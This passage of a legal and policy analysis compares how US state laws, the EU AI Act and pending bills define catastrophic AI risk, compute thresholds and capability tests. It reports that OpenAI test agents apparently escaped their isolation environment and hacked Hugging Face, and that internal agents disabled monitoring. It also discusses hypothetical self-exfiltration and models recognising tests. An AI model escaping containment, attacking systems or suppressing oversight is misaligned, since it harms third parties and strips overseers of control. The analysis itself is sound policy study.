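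The listed causes include a model helping a person with a weapon, but they cover a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal directed a model step by step through an attack that caused $5 billion in damage to a power grid, the harm would be large enough, but the cause would not be on the list. If the criminal instead gave the model one instruction and left it unsupervised, the case would be closer, and a court would have to decide how much oversight is "meaningful". The act's findings mention malicious uses, including AI-assisted hacking, so the legislature may not have intended this gap.

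Three exclusions narrow the definition further. The first covers risks from information that people can find "in a substantially similar form" outside a foundation model. This protects a developer whose model repeats a chemistry textbook, but probably not one whose model combines fragments from 200 papers into working instructions, because nobody had published the fragments in that form. The second covers lawful activity of the federal government, such as military operations. The third covers harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, which adds little because the definition already requires a material contribution.

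The act's whistleblower chapter repeats the definition but applies it to all foundation models, including those below the compute threshold. A safety employee at a frontier developer can therefore have legal protection for disclosing a catastrophic risk from a smaller model, even if the company's published framework doesn't have to cover that model.

### Where New York and Illinois differed

Legislators lowered the casualty figure in SB 53 while it was still a bill. In July 2025 the figure was more than 100 people, according to *Analysis of SB 53 (Wiener)*, a committee analysis for the State Assembly (Bennett, 2025). By September it was more than 50. Legislators had also moved a separate list of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk and added exemptions, according to a later analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

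New York's RAISE Act originally used the term "critical harm". The version the legislature passed in June 2025 set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damages, the Kiowa County Press reported. The harm had to come through large-scale weapons or an AI committing criminal acts, so an AI evading control did not qualify on its own. Future of Privacy Forum adds that the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. This test is stricter than California's, because a developer can foresee many accidents that are unlikely to happen. The one-in-5,000 pandemic, for example, could be a catastrophic risk in California but would not be a probable consequence under New York's bill.

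Most of this contrast no longer applies, because New York amended the act in March 2026, replacing parts of it with California's language. Illinois's SB 315 also follows California. The Center for Data Innovation describes the harm in all these state laws as mass casualties or billion-dollar damage.

### Systemic risk in the European Union

Article 3 of the EU AI Act sets three conditions for systemic risk, none of them numerical. The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which runs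 from the model to the products that other companies build on it.

The difference from California is largest for harms that can't be measured in casualties or dollars. If thousands of employers used hiring software built on the same model, and the model consistently rejected disabled applicants, the harm to fundamental rights could spread as the definition describes. A regulator would still have to show that the risk was specific to the most advanced capabilities, which would be difficult if much older software had the same bias.

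The EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the act, specifies four systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents
- loss of control
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Much of this resembles California's list. The main addition is manipulation, which would matter if a model could change the views of millions of people without committing a crime or escaping anyone's control. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the code narrows systemic risk to these four categories. It gives companies a much clearer agenda than Article 3, but it can't amend the act, so a risk outside the four could still be systemic under the statutory definition.

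### Harms at the edge of the wording

Suppose an AI agent, without human supervision, defrauds 20,000 pensioners of $100,000 each over a year. The total loss is $2 billion, and theft by false pretense is on California's list. But the act requires a "single incident" and doesn't define the term. The developer would argue that these were 20,000 separate frauds, each far below the threshold, and the state would answer that one agent ran one scheme. The instruction to construe the act liberally helps the state, but "single" would mean little if it covered any number of similar events over any length of time.

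The state would have no case if the frauds had no common organizer. If 20,000 swindlers independently used the same model to write convincing letters, no single incident would connect the losses, and each swindler would be supervising the model. The EU definition fits these frauds better because it depends on how widely a harm can spread.

Another difficult case is a model that copies itself to rented servers abroad and runs there for six months without hurting anyone or damaging anything. Under California's definition, the possibility of such an escape can be a catastrophic risk if the model could foreseeably go on to kill people or destroy property. The developer's framework should then address it. The escape itself may still not be a critical safety incident, because the act's provision on loss of control requires death or bodily injury. Under the EU code, loss of control is a specified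 risk with no minimum number of deaths.

Human influence could also decline without any AI system escaping control. Over twenty years, companies might let AI systems choose their investments, staff and suppliers because competitors that did so were more profitable. Governments might follow, until officials could no longer understand or reverse most decisions. California's definition would not cover this, because there would be no single incident, perhaps no deaths or property damage, and the systems would not have evaded control that people had given them. Bostrom and Ord could count a permanent loss of this kind as an existential catastrophe.

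The EU's reference to "society as a whole" could cover gradual disempowerment, but the risk must be specific to the most capable models, and a company could argue that its customers' choices caused the problem. The code's loss-of-control category might also apply, depending on whether a model must resist people or people must only be unable to direct it.

SB 53 defines property as "tangible or intangible", so a purely financial loss, such as an agent's theft of $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency, could meet the threshold. But the act excludes any loss in the value of equity. If an agent's cyberattack on a stock exchange wiped $2 trillion off share prices, none of that loss would count. Presumably the legislature didn't want a fall in a company's own share price after bad news to count as a catastrophe.

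The exclusion covers only equity, so it is unclear whether a fall in the value of bonds or houses counts. A court could infer that it does, since the legislature excluded only shares, or it could hold that a bond that has lost half its price is still intact property. Sales lost during a week-long internet outage raise the same doubt, because a shop has lost income it expected to earn, which isn't obviously property.

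### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Boone (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. According to the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

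On these facts, two of the causes in California's definition are present. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and they evaded their developer's control. But the harm was too small to meet the definition. As far as anyone has reported, the attack killed and injured no one and caused nothing close to $1 billion in damage.

OpenAI's testing could still have posed a catastrophic risk. If the company could foresee that agents with these skills might attack a hospital network or a power grid, the risk existed even though the agents chose a less dangerous target. The complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". But the duty to report depends on whether a critical safety incident occurred, and SB 53 recognizes only these:

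- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk"
- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

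The provisions on model weights and loss of control don't apply if nobody was hurt. The provision on materialized risk probably doesn't either, because a catastrophic risk seems to materialize only when the deaths or damage in its definition occur. A court would probably hesitate to accept the argument that any harm is enough if the risk behind it was catastrophic. Under that reading, a minor theft of data would qualify if the same attack could have disabled a hospital, and the casualty and damage figures would be almost irrelevant to reporting.

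The deception provision is the only one that could plausibly cover the break-in. It has an exception for evaluations designed to elicit deception, but a test of hacking ability isn't designed to find out whether a model will deceive its own developer. The act also requires deception "against the frontier developer", which is harder to show because using stolen credentials deceives the company whose servers accept them. Escaping through a hole in the test environment is also not obviously deceptive. The provision would apply more easily if the agents had hidden their activity from OpenAI's monitors.

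A later disclosure fits the provision better. According to Boone, the Attorney General noted OpenAI's early October report that agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The agents were not in an evaluation designed to provoke such behavior. The state would still have to show that the agents actually did this by deceptive means, and that it materially increased catastrophic risk.

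In *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan calls it "unclear" whether the Hugging Face attack met SB 53's reporting threshold. On the public facts, it more likely did not, unless OpenAI has evidence that the agents deceived its own staff or monitors. SB 53 requires reports only about models above the compute threshold, and this conclusion also assumes that the experimental models had crossed it.

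California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The caption of the complaint cites the state's unfair competition law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and a Civil Code section on stopping public nuisances, but not SB 53. The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and endangered people by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. He wants a court to order changes and make OpenAI give up profits from the practices. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified.

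These older laws have advantages for the state. A nuisance claim doesn't require 51 casualties or a billion-dollar loss, and SB 53's only stated remedy against a developer for breaking its transparency rules is a civil penalty. The state could also use SB 53 indirectly through the unfair competition law, because a breach of another statute can be an unlawful business practice. The complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. If those policies were part of its published framework, that failure would violate SB 53 whether or not the break-in was a reportable incident.

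### AB 1, SB 27 and the successor problem

Two days after the lawsuit, the California governor's office proposed wider incident reporting in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). It also recommended giving the state power to order a model's emergency shutdown and to cap recursive self-improvement. Legislators introduced two bills on these subjects on December 7, 2026, but neither can advance until the legislature returns in January.

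Bauer-Kahan's bill, AB 1, would lower the casualty threshold from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, according to *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026), a CalMatters story in Lost Coast Outpost. The bill would also lower the compute threshold for covered models. The new casualty threshold would not by itself have covered the Hugging Face attack, which apparently injured no one. The bill's broader definition of critical safety incidents is more relevant to that attack. According to Bauer-Kahan's office, the definition would include the loss-of-control incidents of the summer of 2026. Developers would have to report such incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

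According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz 2026), a commentary on both bills, AB 1 would also treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk. Newsom's office describes this as a model being able to design its own successor "without human input". SB 53 doesn't list it as a cause. Designing a better model involves neither a weapon nor a crime, and a model that does so as instructed hasn't evaded control. The developer would have to consider self-improvement only if it could foresee that the successor would cause a covered harm.

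SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by the harm at the end of a chain of events. Adding recursive self-improvement would extend the definition to a process that might begin such a chain. The reason for regulating the process is that people may lose the ability to understand or stop it before it hurts anyone, and a definition that applies only after casualties is useless against that danger. But if the process itself counts as the risk, a developer cannot escape the definition by showing that its system is safe, unless the bill allows that defense.

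The wording also has to specify when recursive self-improvement begins. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, describes it as the point when AI "fully automates" AI research and development. Suppose AI systems propose every experiment, write all the code and choose the design of the next model, while one engineer approves each training run. Because of those approvals, the developer could deny that the research is fully automated or free of human input, even though the engineer may understand very little of what she approves. A definition based on whether humans can meaningfully evaluate the work would handle this case better, though it would be harder to verify.

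SB 27, introduced by State Senator Josh Becker, relies less on that line. It would let the Office of Emergency Services delay or limit the internal use of models that automate AI research, and restrict the computing resources developers devote to such research. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes the bill as an attempt to close the gap between AI capabilities and developers' ability to manage the risks. Officials could tighten the limits gradually without first ruling that recursive self-improvement had begun. However, such limits restrict harmless as well as dangerous research, which is a much greater burden than having to file a report.

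Mowshowitz supports both bills. He expects legislators to fix technical problems in AB 1, and says SB 27 could seriously slow AI progress, which is its purpose. He says he would not have endorsed a bill like SB 27 a year earlier, because he would have worried that it would be implemented poorly or too aggressively. He now thinks recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away and that the risk of waiting is greater.

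### Countable harms and the largest ones

The argument for numerical thresholds is that they give everyone the same test. A company, a regulator and a judge may disagree about whether an accident did "significant harm" to society, but they can usually agree on whether it killed more than 50 people. A company also has fair notice of which accidents it must report. The Center for Data Innovation supports narrow frontier laws partly because broader ones would make developers whose models pose no catastrophic risk pay for audits and reports that protect nobody.

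But a casualty threshold is much easier to apply after an accident than before one. Most of SB 53 concerns prevention, when there are no casualties to count and a developer has to forecast what its model might do. The act leaves each large developer to define its own capability thresholds for this forecast. A court can most easily enforce the requirements that a company publish its framework, follow it and describe it honestly, and none of these depends on the figure of 50.

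Critics have a stronger point when they say the figures could draw attention away from the worst outcomes. California's definition covers human extinction, since it would kill more than 50 people, but the act draws no distinction between 51 serious injuries and eight billion deaths. A safety team with limited time might concentrate on a billion-dollar cyberattack, which is more likely and easier to test for, and do little about a loss of control that could kill everyone. The definition might never lead the team to consider a permanent loss of control that left people alive.

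The same precautions often help with both. Better isolation of test systems makes an ordinary cyberattack less likely and a much more capable model's escape harder. That partly answers the objection for prevention, but not for reporting. *Trust but Verify* describes SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy. If developers have to report an escape only after someone is hurt, the state will learn least about the near misses that could warn it of a larger disaster. Aviation regulators collect reports of near misses because crashes are too rare to provide enough information.

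A legislature could drop the casualty figure for reporting, because an unnecessary report takes only some staff time. It could keep the figure for heavier duties such as shutdowns, since shutting down a model unnecessarily could deprive a company of a product and cut off the hospitals and businesses that depend on it. AB 1 would make it harder to separate the two, because the state could use emergency orders to contain the same critical safety incidents that developers must report. A broad definition that works well for reporting could therefore also let officials suspend a model over an escape that harmed no one. Whether that power is excessive depends on how dangerous the next escape is likely to be, and officials would need evidence from the reports to judge that.

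## Training compute as the test of a frontier model

California and New York impose duties related to catastrophic risk only on companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Legislators like this test mainly because a developer can apply it before training begins. But in December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer operations.

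### Estimating a model's training compute

A language model learns from tokens, which are short pieces of text, usually a word or part of one. Making a prediction from one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more. Training compute is therefore roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The essay *scaling laws as governance clocks* gives this approximation in its account of research from 2020 by Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, and his colleagues. They found that a model's errors in predicting text fall in a regular way as parameters, data and compute increase. This regularity is the best reason to treat compute as a sign of capability.

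Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these models N counts only the active parameters. Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens of general text in a long first stage called pretraining. The formula gives 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 9.6 × 10^25 operations, which is 4% below the threshold. The developer then teaches the model to follow instructions and solve problems, a stage called post-training. If post-training adds 10% more compute, the total is about 1.06 × 10^26 operations. The model therefore exceeds the threshold only if the law counts post-training as well as pretraining.

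One can also estimate compute from the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, 10,000 such chips would need about a year to reach 10^26, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed. This method suits outside checks because a cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, even if it knows nothing about the model's design.

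Heim and Koessler add that a compute threshold is hard to evade, since a developer who uses less compute generally gets a weaker model, and that compute tracks cost, so the burden falls on companies that can afford large training runs. California's legislature set similar criteria for reviewing SB 53's definitions. Under Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, officials must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the act applies, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it.

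Training compute is an inexact measure, even when the threshold is a specific figure like 10^26. Heim and Koessler concede that no standard method for counting exists, but they think the details matter little when the largest training runs grow about fourfold every year. That is a fair answer for the industry as a whole, but not for a developer whose model is 4% below the threshold. SB 53 also counts "integer or floating-point operations" (the wording in National Law Review's summary) without regard to their precision, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one, although it takes fewer computing resources.

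### What SB 53 counts

SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, so the model in the example is a frontier model. The act also covers a company before its model is finished. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, a frontier developer includes anyone who has started training a frontier model and "intends to use" enough compute. If the developer in the example planned the post-training from the start, it became a frontier developer when the run began. If it originally meant to stop at 9.6 × 10^25, it became one only when it decided to continue. A regulator could look for evidence of intent in budgets and chip reservations.

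Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining compute. They point out that the research linking compute to performance measured pretraining alone. Post-training usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and about 14% in one of the most extreme cases they knew of, so leaving it out made little difference. Companies also fine-tune the same model many times, often without the original developer's involvement, and someone would have to measure its compute again each time.

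The argument about quantity is weaker now that developers use large amounts of compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that the Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet models had nearly identical pretraining results but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than its reasoning model o3, but scored 137 on the index while o3 scored 149. A test that counted only pretraining compute would leave out the stage that produced much of the difference in these scores.

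A threshold that counted only pretraining compute would also be easy to evade. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese article on the same data, reports Kaplan's warning that if only pretraining were limited, laboratories could move ordinary text prediction into the reinforcement learning stage. Kaplan was discussing a limit based on how well a model predicts text, but the same move would get around a pretraining compute threshold. It would not work under SB 53, which counts compute from both stages.

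SB 53's wording is less clear about synthetic data, meaning training text generated by another model. A recital in the EU AI Act, quoted by Heim and Koessler, includes "synthetic data generation" in the total, but SB 53 doesn't mention it. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter. If an existing model of the same size had generated a quarter of the 40 trillion tokens in the example, that would have taken about 8 × 10^24 operations. Adding these to pretraining would bring the total to 1.04 × 10^26 even without post-training. A California court could decide that generating the data was part of the "original training run", or that training began only once the data existed. The second reading seems more natural, but it lets a developer leave a growing share of the computation out of the count.

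### Where the figure of 10^26 came from

Executive Order 14110 introduced the threshold of 10^26 operations into American policy in October 2023. This was about twice the training compute of that year's largest model, Google's Gemini Ultra, which *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) lists at about 5 × 10^25 operations. The threshold therefore excluded every model then on the market and would apply to the next generation, about which the government knew least. The European Union chose 10^25, which covered some existing models.

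The threshold of 10^26 operations was a round number that was reasonable for 2023, but nobody had found that models become dangerous at that point. Heim and Koessler write that the risk at different amounts of compute is highly uncertain, and warn that a low threshold may cover too many models and a high one too few.

Later laws kept the 10^26 compute threshold long after the models of 2023 were obsolete. California's vetoed SB 1047 used it, and so did the AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration abandoned that May. California's SB 53 followed in September 2025. According to a State Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill excluded foundation models below the threshold. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold, and Illinois's SB 315, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with the other two state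 laws, follows California's approach. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, leaves the number to a presidential decree, which also set it at 10^26.

Copying the 10^26 threshold lets a company do one calculation for several jurisdictions. Each new law also made the number look more authoritative, although none rested on new evidence about where danger begins. Congress could displace the state thresholds. Newsweek reports that the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would preempt state laws on AI model development for three years, but no one had formally introduced it by early December 2026.

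### How many models will pass the threshold

A fixed threshold covers more models every year as chips improve and companies spend more. The first model above 10^26 operations in the database of the research group Epoch AI was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. By April, according to Kumar and Manning, two public models were above 10^26 and about 30 were above 10^25.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and the length of runs. It assumes that the sizes of other models relative to the largest will be distributed much as in the past. Kumar and Manning start with all the compute used for AI, which they expect to grow about fourfold a year, and divide it among models of different sizes. The table's ranges are 90% confidence intervals for Kumar and Manning, and low and high scenarios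 for Epoch AI.

| Date | Source | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (count) | Kumar and Manning | about 30 | 2 |
| Start of 2027 | Epoch AI | – | about 30 (10 to 80) |
| End of 2028 | Kumar and Manning | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| 2030 | Epoch AI | – | 235 (61 to 528) |

These forecasts do not directly give the number of models or companies that a law will cover. Kumar and Manning point out that some of the models will come from Chinese developers who never offer them in Europe or the United States. On the other hand, both forecasts draw on a database of notable, publicly known models, so they leave out obscure models and those kept for internal use. One developer may also have several models, and SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers above a revenue threshold.

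Even in the low scenarios, the threshold would no longer pick out only frontier models. In Epoch AI's main scenario, the largest training run grows 4.6-fold every year, so the largest run of early 2025 would be about 1/450 the size of the largest one four years later. An agency with enough staff to examine ten models would by then have to examine a hundred.

The law could cover many models without being over-inclusive. A model trained with 10^26 operations in 2030 will probably be much more capable than Grok-3, because its developer will have better methods. Heim and Koessler would raise the threshold if research showed that models just above it posed little risk, or if the threshold began to cover many small developers for whom the burden of oversight outweighed its benefits.

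Kumar and Manning also tested a relative threshold, which would cover any model trained with compute within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. That would keep an agency's work manageable, but the threshold would move with the frontier, so a model's coverage would depend on the size of rivals' training runs.

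### Anthropic's disclosure and the models below the line

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures on how well his company's models predicted text after pretraining, and proposed that laboratories use such figures to set common limits on their progress. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on December 4 with the same kind of figures for Anthropic's models. He also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less compute than the threshold of 10^26 operations, many of them considerably less. He attributed this to better algorithms, which he said had driven most of the recent growth in capability.

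According to 机器之心, Kaplan said that even a company that put no limits on the speed of its own research might be able to stay at the frontier without a single training run above 10^26. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. But much of that compute isn't counted in the total for any one model.

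*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that Anthropic's figure includes post-training, so the company did not stay below the threshold by excluding it. The word "most" leaves room for exceptions, and in a reply Vladimir Nesov points out that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26. He estimates that if Fable 5.0 needed 3 × 10^26 and recent improvements cut the requirement to a third, a developer would still need about 10^26 to match it. On those guesses, the threshold would only just cover the strongest models, and would no longer cover them after the next improvement.

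Under SB 53, a developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10^26 operations. A Claude model trained with 7 × 10^25 operations would not qualify, however well it performed, but Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained any model above the threshold. A competitor that kept every training run at 9 × 10^25 operations and relied on better algorithms could have one of the best models in the world and no duties under the act.

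The same gap would affect incident reports. In September, Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the act had not covered the OpenAI agents' break-in and that Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the act, saw this as a mistake. The break-in was most likely excluded because the act defines an incident narrowly. But if a model had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, its developer would not have had to report the attack even if it had shut down a hospital and killed patients.

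The legislature foresaw part of this problem. In the findings of ETO AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), it acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models "behind the frontier", may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that California may then need more legislation. It doesn't mention that a model at the frontier might need less training compute than the act's threshold.

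*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold every year. It uses a statistical method to place models and tests from different years on a single scale, then compares how much compute developers needed for the same result. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 3 × 10^24 after two. Similarly, 10^26 operations in January 2026, when SB 53 took effect, could do what would have taken about 5 × 10^27 when President Biden signed his order.

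An average across many tests may not hold for the skills that worry legislators most, and progress could slow. But even if efficiency only doubled every year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall by a factor of eight in three years. Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which seemed reasonable in 2024, but a sixfold change every year is fast for a legislature that may take two years to amend an act.

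The disclosure also casts doubt on the forecasts of how many models will pass 10^26. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish wrote that people have often overestimated the compute behind its models, and both forecasts rely on a database that includes outsiders' estimates. Fewer models may therefore pass the threshold than predicted. Over-inclusion would then be less of a problem, but only because more strong models would fall below the threshold.

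### Compute spent after training

A training threshold also leaves out the computation used to run a finished model. This omission matters more now because many models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and developers can run many copies at once.

The model in the earlier example uses about 8 × 10^11 operations for each token it writes. Suppose a chemist has it make 1,000 attempts at a difficult synthesis, each a million tokens long, and keeps the best one. This takes 8 × 10^20 operations, less than a hundred-thousandth of the training compute, but may produce an answer that a single attempt would almost never produce. The model might therefore be dangerous only when someone pays for a thousand attempts, but SB 53 treats it the same way however many attempts a user runs.

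Adding this computation to the total would not work well, because a developer can't know before release how much customers will use a model, and so couldn't tell in advance whether the law applied. The total would also rise with a model's popularity. If a chatbot of the same size wrote 1,000 tokens a day for each of a billion users, it would pass 10^26 operations in about four months, even if they used it only for harmless tasks such as writing recipes and cover letters.

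Executive Order 14110 had a partial solution. Besides setting a threshold for models, it required companies to report computing clusters above a certain speed. Heim and Koessler note that such clusters can run models as well as train them. The government can learn from these reports who could operate thousands of agents at once, but not what those agents can do.

### The dispute over 10^25

The simplest way to cover stronger models trained with less than 10^26 operations is to lower the threshold. Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, according to 机器之心. In October, Politico obtained a confidential draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had written. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the bill reflected a framework the company had promoted since June. Mowshowitz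 writes that California's AB 1 would also lower SB 53's threshold to 10^25.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that this would reach far beyond the leading laboratories. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces his October 17 post, which called some of the draft's ideas potentially reasonable for "true frontier companies". He argued that the draft as written would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. On November 30 he added that rich companies would gain an advantage because they could absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold.

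Kaplan's disclosure four days later weakens that comparison. If most of the year's Claude models used less than 10^26, some of the best models are less than a factor of ten above 10^25. Kaplan spoke only for Anthropic, so other companies may still train at 10^27. But a threshold near 10^27 would leave out Anthropic, which most people would name first or second among frontier developers.

Sacks has better evidence for his prediction that the rule would spread. About 30 models had been trained with more than 10^25 operations by April 2025, and Kumar and Manning expect 103 to 306 by the end of 2028. The cost of crossing the threshold is also falling. In early 2025 Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick, in a statement Willison quotes, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. A well-funded start-up can raise that much.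 A revenue threshold would protect most start-ups for a time, but the compute threshold alone would not.

Lowering the threshold would also help only briefly. If training efficiency improves sixfold every year, developers would need only about 15 months to achieve with 10^25 operations what now takes 10^26. If legislators passed a 10^25 rule in 2027, they would probably face the same argument for lowering it to 10^24 before the end of 2028.

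The harm from wrongly including or excluding a model depends on what the law requires once a model crosses the compute threshold. Heim and Koessler consider compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, and they defend compute thresholds only as a first filter. They argue that the developer of a model above the threshold should have to notify the regulator and test the model, and that the test results should then decide which safeguards the developer needs. They would accept some precautions based on compute alone, provided the developer could later drop them if they proved unnecessary.

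Some of Anthropic's data supports the last point. 机器之心 reports an automated audit of four recent Claude models, in which a lower score meant less misbehavior. The smallest model scored 3.19 and the largest 2.67. The larger models were more capable but, on this measure, better behaved, so ranking them by training compute would have put them in the wrong order for that risk. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model was also the most likely to recognize that it was being tested.

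Anthropic's draft has some of the structure that Heim and Koessler recommend. Once a developer crossed the compute threshold, independent evaluators would examine it and its models. To stop a release, the Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal judge that the model could cause harm on the scale of California's catastrophic risk. A start-up with a harmless model at 2 × 10^25 would have little reason to fear a ban, but it would still need periodic evaluations, and Sacks's complaint about fixed costs applies to those.

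A simpler first step would answer much of that complaint. A developer whose model was trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations could file a short notice with the results of a few standard tests, and undergo a full evaluation only if the results were worrying. A harmless start-up above the lower threshold would then lose some staff time. If the threshold were set too high, no one outside the company would know that a model needed testing.

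## Capability tests and official designation

A definition based on capability would cover dangerous models and exclude mediocre ones, regardless of how much compute or money went into training them. Applying it requires finding out what a model can do. Executive Order 14110 described dangerous skills directly. The European Union compares a model with the best existing ones and uses training compute only as an initial indication.

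### The evidence that "dual-use foundation model" required

The order's general definition of a "dual-use foundation model" began with features that a developer could look up in its own records. These were broad training data, self-supervision (learning to predict parts of the data without human labels), tens of billions of parameters, and usefulness in a wide range of contexts. The model also had to perform well at dangerous tasks, or be easily modified to do so, which was harder to check. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* quotes the order's three examples. A model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, or evade human control through deception.

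To show that a model met the weapons example, officials would have needed to compare people who had the model with people who didn't. The Frontier Model Forum describes such a test in a technical report. Testers ask novices to simulate the main steps of a biological attack, with and without access to a model, and measure how much the model raises their success rate.

Suppose 40 biology students take part, 20 with the model and 20 without it, and six succeed in the first group but only two in the second. If the model made no difference and the same eight students would have succeeded anyway, chance alone would put at least six of them in the group with the model about 12% of the time, so officials would want a larger trial. They would also have to decide whether a rise in the success rate from 10% to 30% was "substantial", whether biology students were "non-experts", and what tools the group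 without the model could use. If that group had last year's chatbot, the new model might add very little, even though both were dangerous.

The definition applied regardless of safeguards, so a model could meet it even if a filter blocked every question about pathogens. Testers would therefore have needed a version without the filter, which usually only the developer can supply. It would also have been hard to show that a model could not be "easily modified", because one team's failure to modify it doesn't prove that a more skilled team would fail.

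The cyberattack example was easier to test, since testers can let a model search for software flaws and check whether each one is real. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026. The model could reportedly find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems without human help. Most officials could have decided that such a model met the definition without a controlled trial.

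By then the order was no longer in force. Its reporting duties had also covered companies that intended to develop such a model. Because a model cannot be tested before it exists, the duties depended in practice on the order's temporary compute threshold.

### How the EU AI Act classifies a model

The EU's strictest rules for models apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", so a model must first be general-purpose. The European Commission (2025), the EU's executive, says in its guidelines on the AI Act that a model probably qualifies if training it took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. But it must also perform a wide range of tasks competently, so a model that only transcribes speech or predicts the weather falls outside the category even if training it took 10^24 operations. By the same reasoning, a protein-design tool would also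 fall outside it, and the Commission could not designate the tool as a systemic risk however dangerous it was.

A general-purpose model belongs to the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which under Article 3(64) must "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The article doesn't specify whether the model must match them overall or only in some skills. Unlike the American order, it doesn't require anyone to show that the model could help build a weapon. The Commission expects the standard to rise as models improve.

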